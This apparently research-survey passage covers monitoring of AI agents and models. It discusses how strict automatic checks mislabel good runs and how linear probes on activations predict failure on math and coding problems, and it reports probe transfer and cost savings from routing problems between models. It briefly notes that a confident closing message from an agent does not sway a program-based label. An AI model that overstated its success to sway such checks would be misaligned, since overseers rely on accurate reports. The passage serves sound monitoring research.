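A program can label a run by comparing the final database or answer with the correct one, so a confident closing message doesn't affect the label. But a strict check can reject good answers. In *AgentRewardBench*, the automatic checks recognized only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One check accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park". These errors leave good runs out of a success-only reference but don't add failures to it. In a labeled-failure reference, the same runs would appear as failures, and the monitor could learn to flag them.

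Answers are easier to check in mathematics, where problems can have known solutions. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used such problems to test whether success is predictable before a model starts writing. They had each model answer every problem several times and recorded whether its most common answer was correct. To predict this result, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.761 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. On programming problems, where success meant that at least one of five attempts was correct, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across models.

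Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC on three sets of problems fell from 0.78 with the least reasoning to 0.64 with the most. Most of that drop comes from a set of 30 problems, only two of which the model got wrong at the highest setting. On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.848 to 0.855. On the third set, 2,975 competition problems, it fell from 0.793 to 0.691, so the effect may be real but seems to depend on the problems.

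They also tested whether a probe trained on one set of problems works on another. The table compares MATH with GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

| Model | Tested on MATH: trained on MATH / GSM8K | Tested on GSM8K: trained on GSM8K / MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 / 0.794 | 0.767 / 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 / 0.589 | 0.640 / 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, least reasoning | 0.845 / 0.662 | 0.761 / 0.710 |
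| GPT-OSS-20B, most reasoning | 0.860 / 0.656 | 0.686 / 0.692 |

The probes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B transferred well in both directions. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a probe trained on MATH predicted success on GSM8K about as well as one trained on GSM8K itself. Probes trained on GSM8K did much worse on MATH than probes trained on MATH, at both settings in the table. These tests all stay within mathematics, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer to programming, which would be closer to moving a monitor from one kind of agent task to another.

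Correct labels also don't ensure that a monitor responds to the run itself. The probe scores a problem before the model begins, so it can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Its scores are still enough to choose a model for each problem. On MATH, choosing models with the probes matched the best single model's accuracy of 92% at about 70% lower cost.

Probes can become more accurate once an agent starts work. In the simulated shop used by Ruan and colleagues, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. Some of that rise may come from the agent learning how hard the task is, for example by seeing what the shop sells. For long research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that scores based on a model's uncertainty partway through a task were of little use for predicting failure. One reason is that an agent can switch to another line of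 research, so its confidence midway may have little to do with its final answer.
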